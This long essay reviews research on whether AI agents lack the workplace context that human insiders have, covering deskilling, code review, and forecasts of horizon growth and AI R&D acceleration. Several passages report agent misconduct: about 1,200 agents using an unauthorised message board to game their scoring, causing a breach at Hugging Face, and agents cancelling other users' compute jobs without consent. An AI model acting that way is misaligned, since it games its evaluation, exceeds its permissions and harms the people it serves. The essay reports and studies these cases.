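Most companies have hardly begun to pool what their agents know. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, calls AI a "single-player" technology in *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), an essay on his site One Useful Thing. He argues that if 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI, the company has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation. Executives tell him that teams of two or three now finish projects that used to take dozens of people, but get in the way of legal, marketing and sales in the process.

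A shared assistant hasn't solved the problem for Mollick's own team. The team uses Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works inside the chat program Slack and takes requests from everybody. Mollick finds that when such assistants need something, they ask whoever started the task instead of the right person. His essay draws on conversations, his own experience and two pieces of research that this section also covers. It is good evidence that companies haven't yet combined what their agents know, but weaker evidence that they can't.

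Some video game studios have started keeping their designs and procedures in plain text files that both staff and models read. Wharton Generative AI Labs (2026), which drew on 20 interviews with people at video game studios, found this practice at those built around AI from the start. Larsen and Moghaddam propose an untested design in which agents would also coordinate only through such files, with a version history that shows every change.

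Agents can also create a shared record without being told to. Barres and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board to game their scoring. This led to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), published two months before his essay on organisations, Mollick admitted he had been wrong to expect groups of agents to need careful organising by people. The two essays are compatible, because agents may work well with each other and still misjudge human organisations.

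Shared records don't guarantee that agents use what is in them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams that had a separate agent for each user. In one setting, an agent at a fully booked clinic had to move a routine appointment to make room for each urgent patient who called. Agents in a team could message each other and read shared notes on every patient. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams running on Claude Opus 5 succeeded with 70% of patients and the single agent with 85%.

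Missing information explains only part of that difference. For 80% of the patients whom the Opus teams failed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. For 57%, the agent handling the patient had them all when it last acted. That agent often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to give urgent patients a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent without these instructions. The notes recorded the facts well enough, but the agents also needed instructions on how the clinic wanted them to use those facts.

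### Reasons to hold something back

Colleagues sometimes withhold or misstate what they know, for good reasons as well as selfish ones, whereas Hayek's planner and Garicano's specialist both have truthful informants. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 users of an agent that Google researchers placed on more than 20 teams for five months, with its own account and permission to act unprompted. When someone asked a colleague how her poster was coming along, the agent replied with a link to the draft, which she hadn't wanted anyone to see yet. Some people moved sensitive conversations about hiring to places the agent couldn't read. Others worried that it would repeat something said in a group of 20 to a channel of 1,500.

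The agent's developers tried to solve this by preventing it from using private conversations in a group. That protected confidences but made the agent less useful. One user pointed out that a good programme manager acts on what people tell her privately without repeating it, and no simple rule about access reproduces that discretion. The interviews are a small sample from one technology company, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

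People also hold back knowledge because it gives them bargaining power. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the café manager benefits from knowing her customers partly because headquarters needs her. If headquarters can copy what she knows, she loses that bargaining power and has less reason to learn about her customers. An agent that collects everyone's knowledge may therefore have less to collect later, because people learn less.

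Others may exaggerate. A department that opens claims_old once a year might call it essential, since it loses nothing by saying so and being without the database could be inconvenient. Current models are not good at resisting this sort of pressure. In another part of the test by Wu, Pappu and colleagues, a model divided resources with a teammate and was told to find the best deal for both sides together. In one task, the teammate claimed the water and firewood for a sick grandfather. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points, but accepted one worth 37 when the teammate threatened to leave. Across these tasks, the flagship models accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81% of runs.

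The concessions reduced joint value only slightly, as the deals still reached 95% of the best possible on average. But an agent that asks 50 departments what they need, and gives way to whoever presses hardest, will get a distorted picture of the company. An experienced manager knows which departments always ask for too much. This is operational context too, and an agent could learn some of it by comparing past requests with what each department later used. Knowing how to approach someone who has stopped cooperating seems harder to learn. When the teammate who held the key fact became upset and withdrew, the flagship models' pass rate was only 45%.

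Giving everyone a personal agent doesn't remove these conflicts. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Agents running on some models from OpenAI and Alibaba cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results, but researchers whose jobs were cut would be unlikely to give the system an honest list of priorities next time.

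### Who may decide

Even with complete and honest information, someone may have to choose between competing requests. Paliskara and colleagues also tested agents acting for four users who each wanted a correction added to a program before its release, when there was time for only some of the corrections. Teams running on Opus 5 delivered 81% of the value of the best possible plan, and about 97% when they knew the release manager's order of priority and were told to drop the last item. A single agent acting for all four users delivered 92% without that help, but the researchers had let it decide for everyone. In a company, three of the users might dispute its right to drop their work.

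In the Google study, one user compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. The agent also misjudged whom to involve, tagging a vice-president in 16 reports of engineering faults. It could have learned to leave her out. But if nobody had decided which of nine equal colleagues it should obey, it could not have found the answer in the records.

An agent can learn from a note that the head of legal has to approve the deletion of claims_old, but the authority to approve it comes from holding the position. If she left, her successor could refuse the deletion on his first morning without knowing anything about the dispute, while the colleague of eleven years, who knows the whole story, still couldn't approve it. An agent might predict the successor's answer almost perfectly, but it would still need his approval to delete claims_old.

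This advantage could therefore outlast any improvement in models, because an agent's authority depends on what owners, managers and the law allow, however much it knows. Companies have begun to delegate some authority, and Google already lets an agent carry out repairs in minor incidents without asking. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021) argues that gathering information in one place makes it easier to centralise decisions too, so an agent that holds most of a company's records may be an obvious candidate for more authority. But keeping a person in charge doesn't ensure they understand the decision, as Alexey Grigorev's accident showed.

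Position also affects who learns what. People tell the head of legal about disputes because she can do something about them. If the company let an agent approve deletions, staff who wanted to keep a database would have to explain their reasons to the agent.

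## Will people keep this knowledge when agents do the work?

People will probably lose some of this knowledge. Their advantage over agents lasts only while they keep learning operational context, and engineers learn much of it through work that agents are now taking over. People could therefore lose their advantage even if agents never improved. In experiments, people understand code less well when AI has written it for them, but nobody seems to have measured whether long-serving staff are losing track of how their own company works.

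### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined factories and aircraft in which a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who handles the hardest cases without the practice that easier ones used to provide.

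Her argument covers two kinds of knowledge. One is long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves, which operators need when a fault is unusual. They acquire it by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall it less easily if they seldom use it. The other is a picture of what the plant is doing now. Operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but someone called to an emergency has no time for that. In a software company, the long-term knowledge corresponds roughly to infrastructure and history, and the current picture to deployment state.

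Watching the computer preserves neither. People can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, and they can copy readings into a log without noticing what the numbers are. They also can't check a computer's decisions when it decides faster than they can and uses more information. At most, they can judge whether the result seems acceptable.

Bainbridge saw that the damage might take a generation to appear. The automated plants of her time were supervised by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift or practice on simulators. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have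 to step in.

All this assumes that automation leaves some failures for people to handle. If agents could handle the rare failures too, losing human knowledge would be less dangerous, but the human advantage would also end.

### How engineers learn a system

Engineers have traditionally learned a company's systems by writing code, reviewing colleagues' changes, handling small incidents and talking to people. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes how a developer who ran into a problem would search for answers, weigh solutions and write a fix they could justify. They learned about the system along the way.

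Agents have taken over more of the code writing than of any other part of the work. According to *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026), Google reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new production code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code and that, according to the team responsible, nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. Probably nobody had a complete model of most large programs before AI either, but a person had usually written each part.

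Reviewing could make up for some of this if people read what agents write. In a November survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations have coding agents review code that the same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

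OneUptime, which makes monitoring software, is an extreme case. On the podcast episode *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), its founder, Nawaz Dhandala, says a team of 22 engineers releases half a million lines of code a week, or about 23,000 each, and reads almost none of it. The engineers instead review the architecture, changes to the data model and how services are structured.

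In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) reports a similar shift among reviewers at a large software company, based on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses. AI both allows and forces them to concentrate on high-level matters such as design and intent. This may preserve some of the most valuable context, since the intent behind a program is hard to recover from its code. But it puts reviewers in a similar position to the operator who can judge only whether a computer's decisions seem acceptable, and it's unclear how long people can judge a design well without working on its details.

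Agents are also taking over small incidents. Claude already responds first to failures in Anthropic's build and test systems. Dhandala describes an arrangement in which an agent investigates an outage at night and writes a fix before waking an engineer to approve it.

There seem to be no comparable figures for conversation. A newcomer who would once have asked a colleague how a service works can now ask an agent. The answer may be just as good, but the newcomer misses whatever else the colleague would have mentioned, such as a supplier dispute that affects an old database.

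### Experiments with programmers

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well 35 participants, including students, academics and professional developers, understood three short pieces of a program. Each participant wrote one piece by hand, produced another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted four or five errors in each piece and asked participants to find them.

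| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

By both measures, people understood the chatbot-assisted code nearly as well as their own and much better than unfamiliar code. The chatbot saved them about ten minutes of programming, and searching for errors took only half a minute longer. The last row matters more for a company like OneUptime, because engineers who never read an agent's code see it for the first time when it fails.

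Agents may do more harm to understanding than chatbots. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses, each with a randomly assigned tool. Half the tools were agents that edited the students' code. The others were chatbots that gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with agents worked faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, which is conventionally a large effect. Students then had to add features without an agent. Those who had used one did slightly better because they started from a better program, but they did worse once that advantage was accounted for.

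Both experiments tested people's understanding of a particular program. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI affects learning a general skill. Fifty-two programmers learned an unfamiliar library, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. Anthropic, where both researchers worked, reports that the gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when they supervise an agent.

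The loss seems to depend on how people use AI. Shen and Tamkin sorted the assisted programmers into six groups by how they used it, and the groups' average scores ranged from 24% to 86%. Those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, did best. But the programmers chose their own approach, so the best scorers may have done better because they were keener to learn.

A trial described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) avoids that problem by randomly assigning how 95 construction engineering undergraduates studied. Those who used AI with a set way of asking questions scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than those who had only lecture slides. Those who used AI without this guidance scored about the same as the slides group. Unguided use can also help. In a trial of 211 people cited in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects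 on Skill Formation* (2026), access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked it to explain things.

These experiments used short programs and lessons, and most of them tested people soon afterwards. None measured whether people learn why a company has a rule or who has to approve a change. They also used older models than engineers have now. A better model might make the problem worse, because users who rarely have to correct it have less reason to read its code.

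### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Medicine provides a more direct test of whether experts lose a skill they already have. Some endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, use AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. A 2025 Polish study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 endoscopists did without the software. Before their clinics introduced it, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. After they had been using it routinely, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats this drop as a signal, not proof, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

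A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
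|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after the software was used. Six of the 13 doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed about the same. However, three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss.

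Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, doctors may regain the lost skill once they have to look for themselves.

This is less reassuring for engineers because a company's systems, unlike the bowel an endoscopist examines, change while the engineers are out of practice. An engineer who takes over after a year of letting agents do the work has to regain old skills and also learn what has changed.

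### Practitioners' warnings

Engineers who handle outages tend to be more pessimistic than these studies justify. Kalache (2026) predicts in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that agents will shorten most outages but that complex ones will take much longer, because responders will have had too little practice. Elizabeth (2026) asks in *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them* where engineers will develop intuition if they deal only with failures nobody has seen before. Neither gives measurements from software incidents, and both write for or work at companies that sell related tools.

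Interviews give their concern some support. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer whose colleagues can't understand the code when there is a bug, so they have AI analyse and fix it, then run tests. This keeps the system working, but the colleagues still don't understand the code.

Kalache, like Bainbridge, recommends simulators. American airline captains have to train or pass a check every six months, including for rare emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. Kalache's employer, Rootly, has helped build a simulated outage at an online shop, with language models playing the chief executive and other colleagues. This could teach engineers to investigate under pressure, but not why their own company's backup system is unusual. To teach that, a company would need simulations based on its own past incidents, perhaps using records like those Google reconstructs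 to test its agents.

### Learning a system from an agent

The same agents could help people learn faster. An agent that had already read the code could have shown METR's contractors where to look. One of Palcuie's newer colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to find the cause of an incident before he did.

People can find a cause quickly without understanding the system, however. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 15 people working on an existing program, in which an AI assistant improved their performance but not their understanding of the code. People who frequently checked the assistant's work understood more. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) reports that, in 621 diaries by 207 students on software projects, some students accepted code they couldn't explain, while others used AI to help them understand it. It concludes that how often someone uses AI is a poor guide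 to how much they understand.

For this reason, seven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed avoid AI for hobby projects or when learning something new. Employers may give people less freedom to make that choice.

### Agents' logs as an organisational record

Delegating work to agents can create records of decisions that might leave no trace if an engineer made them. An agent that ignores an alert, for example, can log its instructions, the systems it queried and what it concluded. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) suggests that teams store agents' instructions, permissions and similar material alongside the code, so that developers can later recover understanding they have lost.

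In the claims_old case, an agent would have had to message the head of legal instead of chatting with her in a corridor. Her reply would be on file, and the next agent could find it even if she had left.

But a log is a more reliable record of what an agent did than of why it did it. The agent's own explanation may be unreliable, and the person who gave the instruction may not have explained its purpose. Logs can also be too long for anyone to read, and people may overlook even short messages, as Knight Capital's staff did. Agents can search logs much faster than people can, so logs may do more to give agents the context they lack than to keep people informed.

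Written explanations by people are easier to follow, but they depend on someone keeping them up to date. *Cognitive Tours* (2026) describes a tool that records a project's decisions and guides newcomers through the code. The tool's developer recorded nothing during one fast coding session with AI, so a colleague joining the next day would have read the opposite of what the code did. The tool now looks for decisions that contradict earlier ones and prompts the developer to write the explanation, so the developer has to understand the change before recording it.

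### Staff turnover

Companies were losing context long before they had agents, because employees leave. Software researchers measure this risk with the "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) cites a study of 133 popular projects in which about two-thirds had a truck factor of two or less.

Even fewer people remember a company's distant past. If a tenth of its staff left each year, regardless of how long they had been there, fewer than a third of those present eleven years ago would remain (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). Only a few people therefore have the veterans' advantage over agents, and the company can lose it quickly if they leave.

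Wheeler argues that companies will also find it harder to see the risk. The truck factor relies on the assumption that whoever wrote a piece of code understands it. When a person merges an agent's code, the project's records may name that person as the author even if they never read it. Wheeler calls the measure meaningless for AI-generated code. Results from Oertel and colleagues suggest that this is too strong, since people understood code they had produced with a chatbot better than code they had never seen. But their participants worked through a few short tasks, while an engineer at OneUptime runs a fleet of agents. Wheeler presents no new data but makes a testable prediction that staff who understand little of a project's code will have trouble resolving incidents, even when authorship records make the project look safe.

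Agents make turnover less damaging in one way, because their logs and notes remain when an employee leaves. But they also make employees who learned the systems by building them harder to replace, because their successors may never get to build anything comparable. Those successors would be Bainbridge's later generation of operators, and they could arrive within a few years at a company where people change jobs often.

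### Passing to agents, lost or shared

Knowledge of how recent code works is moving from people's memories into code, logs and notes. Agents have to reread these records instead of remembering them, but they have the advantage in using them because they read faster than people.

The reasons behind that code are more at risk. An engineer may approve a change without asking why the agent made it, and if the company then deletes the logs, nobody will know the reason. Older history that was never written down is being lost to both people and agents. Agents doing new work don't record what a veteran remembers from 2015, and some of that knowledge is lost with each retirement.

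Trials in which people asked AI for explanations show that people and agents can share context, but doing so takes effort from people who are under pressure to work faster. Neglected instruction files in company projects suggest that many don't make that effort. For now, more context seems to be passing to agents than is being shared between people and agents.

The knowledge people keep is mostly about old history and what they decide among themselves. Their knowledge of old history can only shrink, but they will go on creating new context in conversation for as long as they make the decisions.

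## What do forecasters expect, and how fast could the gap close?

Most forecasters expect agents to keep improving quickly, and several shortened their timelines sharply in November 2026. Few have predicted anything about operational context. If knowing a workplace only makes people faster by a constant factor, agents should close that gap within about 8 to 18 months at recent rates of progress. That estimate doesn't cover facts an agent can't find no matter how long it works.

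### Patel on learning at work

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the best-known argument that models' weak learning on the job would delay automation. In June 2025 he called their lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and didn't expect anyone to solve it in the next few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. He argued that people become valuable at work by building up context and learning from their mistakes over months, which models don't do. He thought this, more than timid management, explained why large companies had changed so little.

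In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes AI companies paying suppliers to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this training would be pointless if the companies were close to building a system that learned as people do, because such a system could pick up these skills at work.

Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

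Patel has since changed his forecast but not his diagnosis. On 13 November 2026, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicted AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that this was most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that such systems will then compress many years of progress into one. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published 11 days later, Patel says that models still lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems, he says, but "it can't be my video editor". (Editing also requires judging footage by eye, so missing context is only part of that problem.)

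His new forecast therefore relies on automated research to remove the obstacle he described in 2025. He expects this to work because computers can check progress in AI research, for instance by measuring how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu objects that finding a measure that models can't exploit is most of the work. Her objection seems especially strong for workplace learning. Learning a new game quickly is a reasonable test of general learning, but it relies on the game's score, and there is no such score for workplace lessons, such as an agent realising that it should have called the head of legal.

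Patel thinks his description of the models has held up for 17 months, but he no longer believes it implies a long delay. Douglas's prediction has less than a month left and looks premature. It could still count as correct if notes and memory stores qualify as "satisfying", but they don't give an agent the practised skill that Patel has in mind.

### Epoch AI and Albanie on missing information

Epoch AI made a related argument in *Where is my ten minute AGI?* (2025). The best models could then complete hour-long software tasks about half the time, yet people still wrote their own e-mails, most of which take less than an hour. Epoch AI gave three reasons: time horizons differ enormously between kinds of task, much work demands far better than 50% reliability, and real tasks depend on surrounding context.

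The third reason is the relevant one here. A model can write a polished email in seconds, but it can't follow up on a conversation without knowing what people said, or answer a job offer without knowing whether the recipient wants the job. Epoch AI considered some of this context easy to supply, for example by giving a model access to a calendar. Supplying the rest might mean routinely recording conversations, which would raise privacy problems and require people to accept having much of their day on record.

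The observation still held in part in autumn 2026, when models continued to fall short on Epoch AI's own tasks. But most of those failures looked like poor judgment, so missing context probably explains less of the gap between benchmark and job performance than the e-mail example suggests.

Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, started from a similar premise in spring 2025 but made a more optimistic forecast. He noted that long tasks often need a lot of context, and that much of this information already existed but people hadn't yet put it in the models' context windows. He called this unused information "context overhang" and predicted that using it would push time horizons well above METR's trend, at first sharply and then more smoothly.

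Horizons did jump soon afterward, with METR measuring o3 at 110 minutes, compared with 59 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about two months older. Doubling every seven months would have taken the horizon to only about 72 minutes in that time. But the jump doesn't confirm Albanie's explanation, because METR's tasks are self-contained, so nobody had given o3 information that earlier models lacked.

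Experiments that change only the information agents are given are a better test of Albanie's idea, but their results are mixed. Developers' instruction files barely helped coding agents, while three short instructions greatly improved the results of the agents at the simulated clinic. The sharp gain Albanie expected seems to occur when the agent is told something it couldn't have worked out for itself, such as how a clinic wants to treat urgent patients.

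### How long a constant factor would last

METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which allows a rough estimate of how long familiarity could keep people ahead. Suppose insiders are faster than newcomers by a constant factor in that range. METR measures an agent's horizon by how long tasks take newcomers, so an agent with an 18-hour horizon could succeed half the time at jobs that take an insider between one hour (if the factor is 18) and 3.6 hours (if it is 5).

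For the same agent's successors to reach 18 hours of an insider's work, the horizon has to grow k-fold. Each doubling multiplies it by two, so the delay is

lag = D × log₂ k

where D is the time the horizon takes to double. A factor of 5 requires 2.3 doublings and a factor of 18 requires 4.2.

Estimates of D have fallen. Kwa and colleagues reported seven months in 2025. The writer Dror Poleg, using METR's results file with models up to April 2026, gives METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days since 2019 and about 129 days since 2023. The report by The Information that Faisal cites put D at 3.6 months.

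| Doubling time | Lag if k = 5 | Lag if k = 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2025 estimate) | 16 months | 29 months |
| 188 days (all models) | 14 months | 26 months |
| 129 days (since 2023) | 10 months | 18 months |
| 3.6 months (The Information) | 8 months | 15 months |

The last two rows are better guides to current progress, though METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used to fit the trend. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the period chosen. When METR updated its method in January 2026, the doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days.

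These figures are delays, not dates by which agents overtake insiders. If agents can do jobs that take a newcomer an hour, then after the delay they can do jobs that take an insider an hour, but they may still fail at longer ones. The calculation also uses a 50% success rate, which few companies would accept. In METR's original study, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, so requiring 80% adds 2 to 2.6 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, the total delay becomes 18 to 29 months.

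Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 between horizons on benchmark-style tasks and horizons on real work give a similar result. If the ratios stayed constant, agents' horizons would need to double 5.0 to 5.4 times to offset them, which would take 21 to 23 months. Missing context can account for only part of that gap.

Some evidence supports treating such gaps as delays. METR found similar exponential growth in the length of tasks agents can complete in several fields outside software, even though the lengths differed widely between fields. If work that depends on context follows the same pattern, agents will improve at it at about the usual rate from a lower starting point, but nobody has measured that trend.

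### Short jobs and long jobs

A constant factor is probably the wrong model, since the extra time METR's contractors needed was similar on every job, about 80 minutes on average. If a newcomer always needs those 80 minutes to settle in, the ratio depends on how many minutes (t) the job takes an insider:

k = 1 + 80/t

| Insider's time | Newcomer's time ÷ insider's time | Lag at 129 days per doubling |
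|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17 | 17 months |
| 20 minutes | 5 | 10 months |
| 4 hours | 1.33 | 2 months |
| 40 hours | 1.03 | 6 days |

This model probably understates the value of familiarity on a week's work, because larger jobs usually require people to learn more about the system. When METR's paper came out, some readers made a more moderate version of the argument, suggesting that a job that takes a month for someone who knows the code, such as adding an optimisation to a complex compiler, might take a skilled newcomer two to four months. That difference is one or two doublings, or about four to eight months of AI progress.

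If the ratio does shrink on longer jobs, veterans will keep their advantage longest on small tasks, where they know at once which line to change. That advantage has limited commercial value, because a company can wait 80 minutes for a repair, and an agent, which reads code much faster than a contractor, may need only a few minutes to get oriented.

Neither model works for facts that no search would find, like the phone call about the claims_old database. Such facts put a ceiling on the success rate. If a share q of an agent's jobs depends on something that no record reveals and the agent doesn't ask about, then

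P(success) = (1 − q) / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is METR's curve multiplied by 1 − q. A longer horizon h lets the agent succeed at longer jobs, but if q is 10%, its success rate cannot exceed 90% at any job length. A company that requires 95% could not get there through longer horizons alone. It would have to record the facts or get the agent to ask for them. Either could happen quickly, and neither depends on the doubling time.

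The ceiling could also be lower in practice for the jobs that companies care about most. A missing fact about an online shop's design leads to an hour of rework, while one about a legal dispute could make the company lose the case. A failure rate of one in ten would count both failures equally.

### People who supply the context

Even when agents can do most of a job, someone may still have to tell them what they need to know. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process:

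speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that becomes faster and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a team's project takes 40 hours, of which people spend 12 (30%) explaining the situation to agents, answering questions and checking assumptions. Agents do the other 28 hours of work (p = 0.7) ten times faster (s = 10), in 2.8 hours. The project now takes 14.8 hours, so the team is 2.7 times as fast. If the agents worked instantly, the project would still take 12 hours, and the team would be 3.3 times as fast.

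The 30% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The next table shows what happens if agents take over part of the 12 hours and do that part ten times faster.

| Context work that agents take over | Speed-up | Limit with infinitely fast agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| One third | 3.6 | 5 |
| One half | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Two thirds | 5.3 | 10 |
| All | 10 | None |

Making the agents another ten times faster at everything except context work would raise the speed-up only from 2.7 to just under 3.3. Having them take over a third of the context work would raise it more. A company in this position should therefore care more about whether the next model can find out whom to ask than about how fast it writes code. It also has a reason to spend money on better records, even if it expects much better models soon.

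The amount of context work could change, however. If agents' questions raised it from 12 hours to 17, the speed-up would fall to 2.0. Running several agents at once doesn't remove the limit, because someone who has to spend 12 hours on each project can support only about three projects in a 40-hour week. But people need to give an explanation only once if the agent stores it for later projects. The limit is therefore strictest in the first months after a company adopts agents, and in workplaces where explanations soon go out of date.

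One part of a job can speed up much more than the job as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding had been half of an engineer's work and had become eight times faster, with no change in the rest, the engineer would be only 1.8 times as productive.

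### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence about how much AI speeds up a whole organisation. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

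The estimate rests on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

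METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.) The bottleneck analysis would have been the most useful part here, since it might have shown whether Anthropic's researchers spend much of their time supplying context.

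The assessment doesn't directly show how well agents handle context. Benchmarks with clear answers usually give the model all the information it needs, and Lorica notes that it's unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. A model could improve twice as fast on such tests without getting any better at noticing that a project has moved to a new roadmap.

If the ability to find and use context improves along with general ability, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on some hidden facts, then faster progress shortens the lag. Doubling the pace would cut a lag of 10 to 18 months to 5 to 9 months. This estimate may count some of the acceleration twice, because the recent models that shortened METR's doubling time may already have benefited from it.

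The other implication is that missing context evidently hasn't prevented agents from taking on a lot of work in a real organisation. Anthropic's researchers work with unwritten history, half-finished projects and colleagues' preferences, as people do elsewhere, and AI has still sped them up. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic's staff know what Claude needs to be told, and they have strong reasons to arrange their records around it. An insurance company with a 20-year-old claims system would probably benefit less from the same model.

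### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic also surveys its staff on how much its models help and whether they could replace researchers. These surveys could be direct evidence of what agents lack at work. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress, and that the gains were more in carrying out engineering work than in research judgment. That judgment includes both general skill, such as designing a fair experiment, and context, such as remembering that a colleague tried the same idea last year and why it failed.

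The surveys don't separate these well, and METR doubts that they establish even the simpler claims. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the survey.

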